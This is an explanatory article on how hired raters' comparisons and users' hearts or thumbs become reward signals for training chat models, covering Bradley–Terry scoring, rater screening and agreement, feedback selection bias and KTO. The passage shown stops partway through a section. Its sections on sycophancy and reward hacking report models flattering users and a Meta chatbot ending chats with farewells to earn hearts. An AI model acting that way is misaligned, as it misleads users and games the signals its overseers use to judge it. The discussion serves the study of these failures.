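# Hired raters and user feedback as sources of reward for chat models

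## How human judgments become reward, and who can supply them

A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, is a large language model that a company has trained further to answer people in conversation. The first and longest stage of its training teaches it only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model at that first stage, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline from a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

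In part of that further training, the model learns to copy example answers. Another part rewards answers that pass an automatic check, which works for arithmetic and much computer code. Most requests to a chat model have no such check. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, so companies ask people to judge. Judging is easier than writing, so someone who could not have written the letter can usually tell which of two drafts is better.

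Human judgments of a chat model's answers come from hired raters and from users. Companies pay hired raters, usually through a contractor, to judge answers by written guidelines. Users press a thumbs-up, leave a heart or give a rating on an answer they have just received, and these marks are called user feedback.

### From a judgment to a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing answers. The policy writes two or more answers to a prompt, and people judge them. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict the judgments. The policy then answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The company can then collect judgments on the improved policy's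 answers and repeat the process. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for chat models with OpenAI's InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the process about once a week.

The learning algorithm requires a score for every answer the policy tries, and no company can have a person score each one, so a reward model provides the scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer.

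Raters rarely supply that number. What they usually supply is a pairwise comparison: of these two answers to the same prompt, this one is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that A's chance of winning is its share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number, positive or negative, gives

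P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

and r is the reward. If 73% of raters prefer A, the reward gap r_A − r_B is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives 2.2. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own.

Training finds these gaps by minimising a penalty, which for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the current gap is 1.0 in A's favour, a vote for A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a vote for B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, that same gap of 1.0 gives the smallest total penalty.

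The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much the difference mattered. It is 4.6 if 99 raters in 100 prefer the version without a typing error, but only 1.0 if 73 in 100 pick the better medical advice. Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they feel. Bai and colleagues used those answers to drop the weakest preferences, then counted the remaining comparisons equally.

How well does the formula describe real judgments? Bai and colleagues checked their reward models against comparisons held back from training. For models trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the share of correct predictions followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The agreement covers answers of the kind the reward model has seen, however, and the same researchers found serious failures once training pushed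 the policy towards much higher scores. The usual remedy is a brake. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the policy's reward for giving answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the brake. An answer that has become far more likely than it was at the start has to earn a higher score to be worth giving.

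User feedback more often arrives as binary feedback, a single positive or negative mark on one answer. The reward model then predicts the probability of that mark, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did at Meta with heart reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Such a mark depends on the judge's standards, which can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes calling both answers bad still rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024. These votes were not thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks, but the same shift plausibly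 affects those too, so a thumbs-up from 2023 may not mean the same thing as one from 2026. A preference for one answer over another should be more stable.

The difference between these formats only partly matches the difference between hired raters and users. Raters sometimes score single answers, for instance on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT has at times asked users to pick between two answers. Some methods also don't need a separate reward model. Lambert describes a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, so human choices still shape the result.

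A company can also use both raters and users as judges. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals together, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour, so companies often decide how much weight to give each group instead of choosing one.

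### Five questions about a judge

The arithmetic is the same whoever supplied the judgment. The judge's situation differs, and five questions are enough to describe it.

| | Hired rater | User giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | A paid reader outside the conversation | The person who asked |
| What does the judge see? | A transcript, usually with two or more answers side by side | Usually one answer, along with the user's own knowledge of the situation |
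| Who lives with the answer? | Somebody else | The judge |
| What information does the model have about the judge? | Nothing about the individual, though training can fit the tastes of raters in general | Whatever the user has written, sometimes including earlier conversations |
| What is the judge asked to value? | The qualities named in the guidelines | Usually nothing in particular |

A first-party judgment comes from the person who had the conversation, and a third-party judgment comes from someone who only reads the transcript. Some dialogue research collects both. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), participants answered a questionnaire after each dialogue, and annotators who had not taken part then judged some of the same dialogues. The study kept the two sets of judgments separate because nobody knew whether either group's impressions of stylistic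 similarity corresponded to what the participants liked.

The row about information needs a qualification, because hired raters can be influenced too. Suppose a user writes three messages about her faith in a particular diet and then asks whether it works. Her messages are evidence of what would please the judge if she will rate the answer herself, but not if a hired rater will. Training can still teach the policy what raters tend to like, and the policy can cater to those tastes in every answer, but it can't tailor an answer to the particular rater who will read it.

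Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow the preferences in their instructions or their own. Users have no instructions, so a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that it arrived just when the user wanted to stop.

### Judges who fit neither column

Some crowdworkers hold the conversation themselves. In Bai and colleagues' study, they wrote to the model about any task or topic they liked, saw two replies at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Like other hired raters, they were paid and had instructions, but they were judging replies to their own messages. They mostly had no stake in the answer, since a person who asks for a travel plan in order to complete a task may never take the trip. In a separate set of conversations, workers used the same interface but tried to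 provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, so a choice could have the opposite meaning depending only on the company's instructions.

People who build these systems have not settled whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers. Lambert credits the question to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, and says the reason to separate the roles is that a judge who did not write the prompt is less exposed to flattery. But separating them makes it hard to collect judgments over many turns, because the conversation has to continue in real time while someone other than its author chooses between the replies.

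Visitors to Chatbot Arena are more like ordinary users than hired raters are. They bring their own prompts, nobody pays them, and they vote without guidelines. The models receive only what the visitor types. But visitors see two answers side by side, unlike in ordinary use. They may have come with a real problem or just to try out the models, so it is unclear how many are affected by the answer they get. The votes serve mainly to rank models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the site has used the Bradley–Terry model to turn them into ratings.

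AI judges can be classified partly by whose judgment they imitate. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a language model to predict which of two responses "human expert annotators" will favour, so the model stands in for hired raters. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the model examples of one person's past choices and asks it to judge a new pair as that person would. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) has a model judge answers from several points of view and gives quadruple weight to an "Everyday User", described as a regular person and not an expert.

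The AI judge standing in for an everyday user is still a third party. It has only the text of the question and answers to go on, and bad advice has no consequences for it. Strictly speaking, the same is true of every reward model. One trained on users' heart reactions scores new answers with no user present, by estimating how people who write such messages have tended to react. It can therefore learn users' weakness for hearing what they want to hear, along with whatever knowledge of good answers their reactions reflect, but not what a particular user knows and never typed.

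### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy is a failure that comes up with both hired raters and user feedback. It means telling people what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

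Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. When Han and colleagues trained a model heavily on heart reactions, it began ending conversations with phrases like "bye, sending love!", because farewells had often earned hearts. Ending a conversation early isn't especially flattering, so reward hacking need not be sycophantic. Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking when flattery, rather than help, raises a reward that was meant to track help.

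Hired raters also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing broken web links. Training on those choices would reward a policy for including links, whether or not they work.

When users supply the reward, a model can learn from their messages what they would like to hear, and then say it. A hired rater outside the conversation cannot be influenced in the same way, but knows less about the user and may reward an answer that reads well even though it would have failed that user. The choice between them depends on which weakness does more damage, and for what kinds of answer.

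## How hired raters' judgments are collected and used

Companies used to publish more about their raters than they do now. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. OpenAI had explained its procedure for InstructGPT in March 2022, and Anthropic explained its own a month later. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), a report on the chat models of that name, is a later exception, at least in describing how the company tested its raters. Information about current practice has to be pieced together from research papers and the press.

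### Finding prompts and raters

OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out early InstructGPT models on the Playground, its web page for experiments. OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that it could train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training set. Customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3, so the raters wrote prompts themselves for the first InstructGPT model, basing some on uses that people had described when they applied for access. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training data.

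At Anthropic and Meta, the raters wrote the prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers held whole conversations, while Meta's raters wrote a message and then chose between two answers to it. Raters who write their own prompts know what they meant, but the prompts then reflect what paid workers think of asking. Anthropic sent its workers suggestions, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it. OpenAI's raters worked with real customer requests, so they had to infer what the customer wanted. OpenAI told them to do their best, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

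OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared both with their own judgments. The researchers also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. Because the company could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

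Meta's screening began with a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In a later test of 31 questions, candidates graded and ranked answers, and they passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose workers by their writing instead of screening for agreement. From the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, they picked those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who write well also judge well.

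### What raters see, and what the guidelines tell them

InstructGPT raters saw a customer's text and the model's answers to it. They graded each answer overall from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. Then they ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. They could not see where the customer meant to use the text. OpenAI at first asked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

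Raters also needed instructions for cases where good qualities conflict, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When evaluating the finished models, it told them to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. They could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. In borderline cases, raters were told to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

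So OpenAI used different standards to train the model and to evaluate it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later, because which requests to refuse depends on the application and a model might learn to refuse innocent ones too. They also wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could lead to harm. Training was unlikely to correct this, because the raters had put helpfulness first.

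The reversal shows that a company can change which answers paid raters are supposed to prefer by rewriting a paragraph of their instructions. Anthropic's detailed instructions included worked examples. If a worker asked for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, the worker was never to reward an exact fare, because the model had no way to look fares up. A reply that admitted this and offered a rough estimate was a good one. The model was also supposed to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A developer can likewise tell raters to mark down flattery, or to prefer a proper refusal to a dangerous answer. It could print the same request beside a thumbs-up button, but it cannot train users to follow it, and a user who has just been refused has little reason to reward the refusal.

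Meta gave its raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. When collecting safety data, it also recorded whether each answer was safe, and it left out every comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Raters don't always follow their guidelines, though, and sometimes they follow them too closely. Anthropic's workers favoured replies with broken links even though their instructions told them to be very suspicious of any web link. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility about what the model doesn't know. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the humility instruction was partly to blame, but they did not test this.

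### How far raters agree

The raters who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of that data and had not gone through the screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the contractors did about as well as could be expected.

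An agreement rate of 73% between raters leaves it unclear how accurate a reward model can get. Suppose that raters are interchangeable and there are no ties. If they all agree on 45% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest, even a perfect reward model, one that always picks the more popular answer, will match a given rater only about 73% of the time. If every comparison instead splits raters 84 to 16, two raters will still agree 73% of the time, but the perfect reward model will match a rater 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of other raters, which is close to the maximum in the first case and well below it in the second.

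Having several raters judge each comparison would show how a group splits on it, but to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. The reward model therefore has to estimate the split from labels on similar comparisons.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. The usual remedy, planting questions with known answers among the tasks and correcting the raters who miss them, worked badly for open conversations. When workers reviewed each other's choices, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to pick. Dismissing workers for low agreement would have lost some of the most useful conversations. In a comparison of only about 320 examples, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers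 did, presumably because individual mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of judgments.

Raters' errors do not cancel out when they lean in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right, but a company that never checks for consistency will not know how many of its labels depend on inconsistent annotators.

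### Training the reward model and keeping it current

OpenAI asked raters for rankings because one ranking yields many comparisons. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. The pairs overlap heavily, since each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, and a reward model trained on them in shuffled order soon overfit. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

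Meta showed only two answers, from different versions of the model, and asked how much better the chosen one was: significantly, slightly and so on, in four steps. It then put the strength of the preference into the training penalty, which became

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. A margin of 1.0 raises the penalty for a reward gap of 1.0 from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart, and the gap comes to depend partly on how much the difference mattered to the rater. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially where the answers differed clearly. On held-out comparisons, that model picked the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called it significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were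 unsure.

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because the policy starts to write answers unlike any that the raters judged. Meta therefore collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from its latest models. Anthropic also worked in weekly rounds and collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. OpenAI described the same process but mostly completed only one round, with most of its comparisons coming from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. For Meta's next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes new comparisons in every round, some with a third answer that a rater had edited and that ranked above the two originals.

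### Specialists, rubrics and AI judges

The InstructGPT raters worked on tasks ranging from stories about bears to summaries of news articles. By 2025, models were writing long professional reports that a generalist could not easily judge, and researchers were asking specialists to write rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each of which an answer either meets or fails. An AI judge can check any number of answers against the rubric and add up the criteria each answer meets. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where no program can verify the answer.

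Writing a good rubric is slow. For *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark rather than a training set, 38 people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience spent around 10 to 20 hours on each task and wrote around 15 to 60 criteria for it. Reviewers marked 41.4% of those criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Six specialists wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), which trains models on travel planning and research tasks. Their handbook required every criterion to be a single claim that someone could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing.

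AI judges also label comparisons directly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers gave language models nearly the same written guideline as their human annotators, along with up to eight examples of labelled pairs. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while AI annotators did so on more than 90%. Models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so the higher agreement isn't evidence that the AI judges were right more often. Agreement between humans and AI judges was mostly close to 80%, about the same as between two humans.

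Some people now check the results of training instead of supplying the reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trains a model on written criteria for each prompt. Three non-experts then compared 150 pairs of answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Two leaned toward the same version of the model, and the third was split 68 to 70.

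Rubrics still depend on human judgment, since anything a rubric's writer forgets to list earns no reward. Some developers save specialists' time by having a model derive the rubric from a reference answer. According to *JudgmentBench*, nobody yet knows whether this works as well in fields where experts dispute the reference answer.

### What the method costs

In 2022, RLHF was cheap compared with building the model. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had required, and Ouyang and colleagues put the whole expense, including data, at a fraction of GPT-3's. But each judgment takes longer when the answers are longer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 annotators who were to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of reports. At that pace, a thousand comparisons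 would take about 170 to 250 hours, and a collection the size of Meta's would take more than 230,000. The researchers also had any pair redone if an annotator had finished it in under three minutes.

Commercial raters may instead be under pressure to work quickly. Anthropic paid its workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, by the task, so they earned more per hour if they finished conversations faster. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report on people who rate Google's AI. One rater had 30 minutes per task when she started. Within months she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per response, and she came to doubt the quality of her work. This is one worker's account, not a measured error rate, but 15 minutes seems too short to check 500 words of unfamiliar claims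 properly.

Raters may have to judge claims about subjects they know little about. OpenAI generally told its raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Contractors rating Google's Gemini models had a similar rule until the company reportedly changed it in December 2024. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* quotes the new wording as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Someone with no scientific training could therefore be rating an answer about cardiology. Both Techzine and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relied on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, and Google replied that such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The reports show what raters were told, but not whether their mistakes affected the reward. If such ratings do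 affect the reward, the model learns to give answers that convince laypeople.

Another question is whose values the labels reflect. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that the raters represented humanity, and wrote that the model was also learning the researchers' own preferences, since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgment instead of contributing their own. It cites as further evidence the screening process, in which candidates who agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time could be rejected.

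The second, unscreened group of raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, which is some evidence that the result did not depend on the particular people OpenAI had picked. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, and GPT-3 was easy to beat. On contested subjects, a reward model trained on one vote per comparison cannot record that a minority would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text is about a minority group, its members' judgments should perhaps count for more.

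## How thumbs and reactions from users are collected and used

Users rate answers for free as they chat, so a company that learns from their ratings doesn't need to recruit or screen raters, but it has to work out afterwards what the ratings meant. Han and colleagues published an unusually complete account of how Meta trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot on users' heart reactions and tested them on real users.

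### Choosing a signal and recording it

A chat product can record thumbs, emojis and comments, as well as whether users copy text, ask for another answer, or leave. Engineers often call deliberate responses explicit feedback and ordinary behaviour implicit feedback, but usage varies. Han and colleagues, for example, class hearts as implicit.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on another Meta product, a set of AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. The last is plentiful but hard to interpret, since a user may write again because the answer was charming or because it missed the point.

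Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". To check the link with satisfaction, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. When the share of answers a user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. The same difference in the share given a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

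Those differences are modest. If half of the users who hearted no answers stayed, 8% higher odds would mean that about 52% of those who hearted one answer in ten, a rate ten percentage points higher, did. The comparison also can't show that good answers made users stay, because cheerful or enthusiastic people may both leave more hearts and come back more often, whatever the model tells them. Still, Meta chose hearts, which had the strongest positive link to users staying of the three signals.

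For each answer, the training data held up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the answer itself, and whether it had received a heart. Before training, Nie and colleagues filtered the conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3% of the conversations. Without that limit, the fans of a few popular characters would have strongly influenced how all the others talked.

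### Rare marks and silent users

Meta AI users have to hold a finger on a message and pick the emoji to leave a heart. About 0.1% of the model's messages received one, so a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts. A predictor could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

Han and colleagues dealt with this by raising the proportion of hearts in their training set to 10%, or 100,000 of a million examples. At the natural rate, that many hearts would take about 100 million messages to collect. The change makes hearts look far more common than they are, but in a predictable way. The odds of a heart rise from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111, so the log-odds rise by ln 111, or about 4.7. An ideal predictor adds the same 4.7 to every answer's log-odds, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Subtracting it from the log-odds recovers the real probabilities.

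Rebalancing doesn't settle what the missing hearts mean. The predictor learned from a label of 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, and most of the zeros came from people who simply didn't react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a positive mark as the product of two things: the user liked the answer, and the user was inclined to act on it. If q is the chance that an answer satisfies and t is the chance that a satisfied user marks it, the chance of a mark is q · t. Among unmarked answers, the share that satisfied is

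q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

If 70% of answers are good, and users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good answers and none of the bad ones, then 69.8% of the answers without a thumbs-up are good. When thumbs-ups are this rare, the lack of one is almost no evidence that an answer was bad.

A policy can increase this product, and so earn more marks, by satisfying more people, which raises q. It can also earn more marks without giving better answers, by writing the sort of message that people tend to mark, which raises t. Wang and colleagues give the example of copying. People copy a useful factual answer into their notes but rarely copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it, so a predictor trained on copying would undervalue good conversation.

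To correct for this, they train two predictors together, one for liking and one for the inclination to act, and use both to estimate how many of the unmarked answers were good. They prove that the result is unbiased if those estimates are correct. That is a strong assumption, because marks alone give only the product of q and t, and something else has to determine how to split it. The tests used existing preference datasets with simulated marks, so they don't show how well the method would separate liking from clicking in a real product.

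Thumbs-down buttons provide definite negative feedback, but the totals also depend on how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user. If satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 3% of the time, the answers receive 70 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the clicks are positive, even though every click is honest and 70% of the answers satisfy the user.

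Suppose 70% of 10,000 answers satisfy users, who click thumbs up on 1% of those answers and thumbs down on 3% of the rest. The company receives 70 thumbs up and 90 thumbs down. It can't work out the 70% satisfaction rate from these clicks alone, because it would see the same counts if 44% of answers satisfied users and everyone clicked on 1.6% of answers. If the company knows that unhappy users are three times as likely to click, it can divide the 90 thumbs down by three and correctly estimate the rate as 70 out of 100. If it wrongly believes that they are twice as likely, it gets 61%.

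Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, found the same problem in a larger simulation. They took a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 had already graded, counted 62.5% of them as good, and simulated users who gave feedback more often when dissatisfied. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to give feedback, only 26% of it was positive. Across all settings, the raw share of positive feedback differed from the true share of good answers by 2.5 to 43 percentage points.

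Their correction sorts conversations by topic and adds rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. It reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Versions without those assumptions mostly failed, for the reason shown in the example above. In the one setting where dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the raw share was off by 2.5. An operator therefore has to know something about its users' habits before the method is worth using. Morandi and Viswanathan also mention a deployed system whose quality was 34% based on feedback, when the recovered figure was 83%. That comparison comes from their own earlier publication, and the 83% is itself an estimate, so it is weak evidence about how large the gap usually is.

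These distortions are worse for measuring quality than for training, because a training algorithm mostly compares answers to the same prompt. If people who ask about tax click less than people who ask for poems, all the answers to a tax question get lower scores, and the best one can still rank highest. The distortion does not cancel when the answer itself affects whether people click, as when one reply ends with a warm goodbye and another ends with a question.

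Users can also poison feedback by giving ratings meant to steer the model rather than judge the answer. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial.

### Training on one mark at a time

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer doesn't suit the pairwise training used with hired raters' choices. The Bradley–Terry loss requires two answers to the same prompt, and a user normally sees only one. Pairing a praised answer from one conversation with a criticised answer from another doesn't help, because the two users wanted different things. For example, one user may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre birthday poem, while another gives a thumbs-down to a careful explanation of a tax penalty.

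The simplest solution is to predict the reaction itself. Han and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and replaced its output layer with one that gives the probability that a user will react with a heart. The training penalty has the same logarithmic form as the one used for pairs of responses.

Researchers used Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons to test whether a reward model trained on individually labelled replies can identify the better of two answers to the same prompt. They kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad according to the crowdworker's choice. A reward model trained on these single labels picked the better reply only about 3 percentage points less often than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. However, these labels were cleaner than users' thumbs, because a crowdworker had compared each reply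 with an alternative and the labelled replies were chosen at random, not by users' willingness to click.

In tests on conversations from after the training period, the predictor scored an answer that had received a heart higher than one that had not about 85% of the time. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

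They also scored ten past versions of Meta's model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. It is quite uncertain with only ten points (a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99), but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the predictor useful for spotting a release that users will like less. None of the ten versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the result is little evidence of how well the predictor holds up when a policy is learning to raise its score.

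A company can also adjust the policy directly on answers marked good or bad, without pairs of answers or a separate reward model, as in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

The method starts with the log-ratio from the RLHF brake, which measures how much more likely an answer has become under the policy π than under the starting model π₀:

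g(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The reference point z is the average of g over the answers that the policy itself would give. Each marked answer then has a value:

- v = λ_good · σ(β(g − z)) if the mark was good
- v = λ_bad · σ(β(z − g)) if the mark was bad

As before, σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). The two λs are weights for good and bad marks, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for the answer's mark. This trains the policy to make praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely, relative to how far its answers have shifted in general.

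With β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1, an answer exactly at the reference point has a penalty of 0.5, whether the mark was good or bad. If training raises g to 10 above the reference point, the penalty falls to 0.27 for a good mark and rises to 0.73 for a bad one.

The reference point, z, keeps the policy from gaining much by raising the probability of a praised answer through a change that shifts all its answers, because z rises too. The policy has to learn what was particular to the praised answer. Computing z exactly would require generating many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt. When they removed z, scores fell by about 4 points on two tests of reasoning and mathematics.

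The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so an answer far from the reference point has little further effect on training. This helps when a user pressed the wrong button, because the policy is not pushed hard to fit a mark that contradicts the rest of the data, but it also keeps the policy from learning much from correct marks on difficult examples.

The weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the good examples together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With the 70 thumbs-up and 90 thumbs-down from the earlier example and λ_bad set to 1, λ_good would be between about 1.3 and 1.9. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_good to 13.33, and the resulting model still did better than one trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that adjusts the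 policy on pairs of responses.

Another experiment with KTO used only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 rated the KTO model's answers above a set of reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points either way, so KTO probably did about as well with much less data.

These results show that an algorithm can learn without pairs, but not that thumbs are as good as raters' comparisons, because the good and bad examples came from splitting up preference datasets. The weights can restore the balance between good and bad marks, but they can't recover the opinions of users who gave no feedback.

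### Mixing hearts with raters' rewards

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot with three reward models. One predicted hearts from users, one scored helpfulness and had learned from annotators' pairwise comparisons, and the third scored safety and had learned from comparisons by expert annotators. Two of the three rewards therefore came from hired raters, so the experiment tested the effect of adding user feedback to raters' judgments rather than training on hearts alone.

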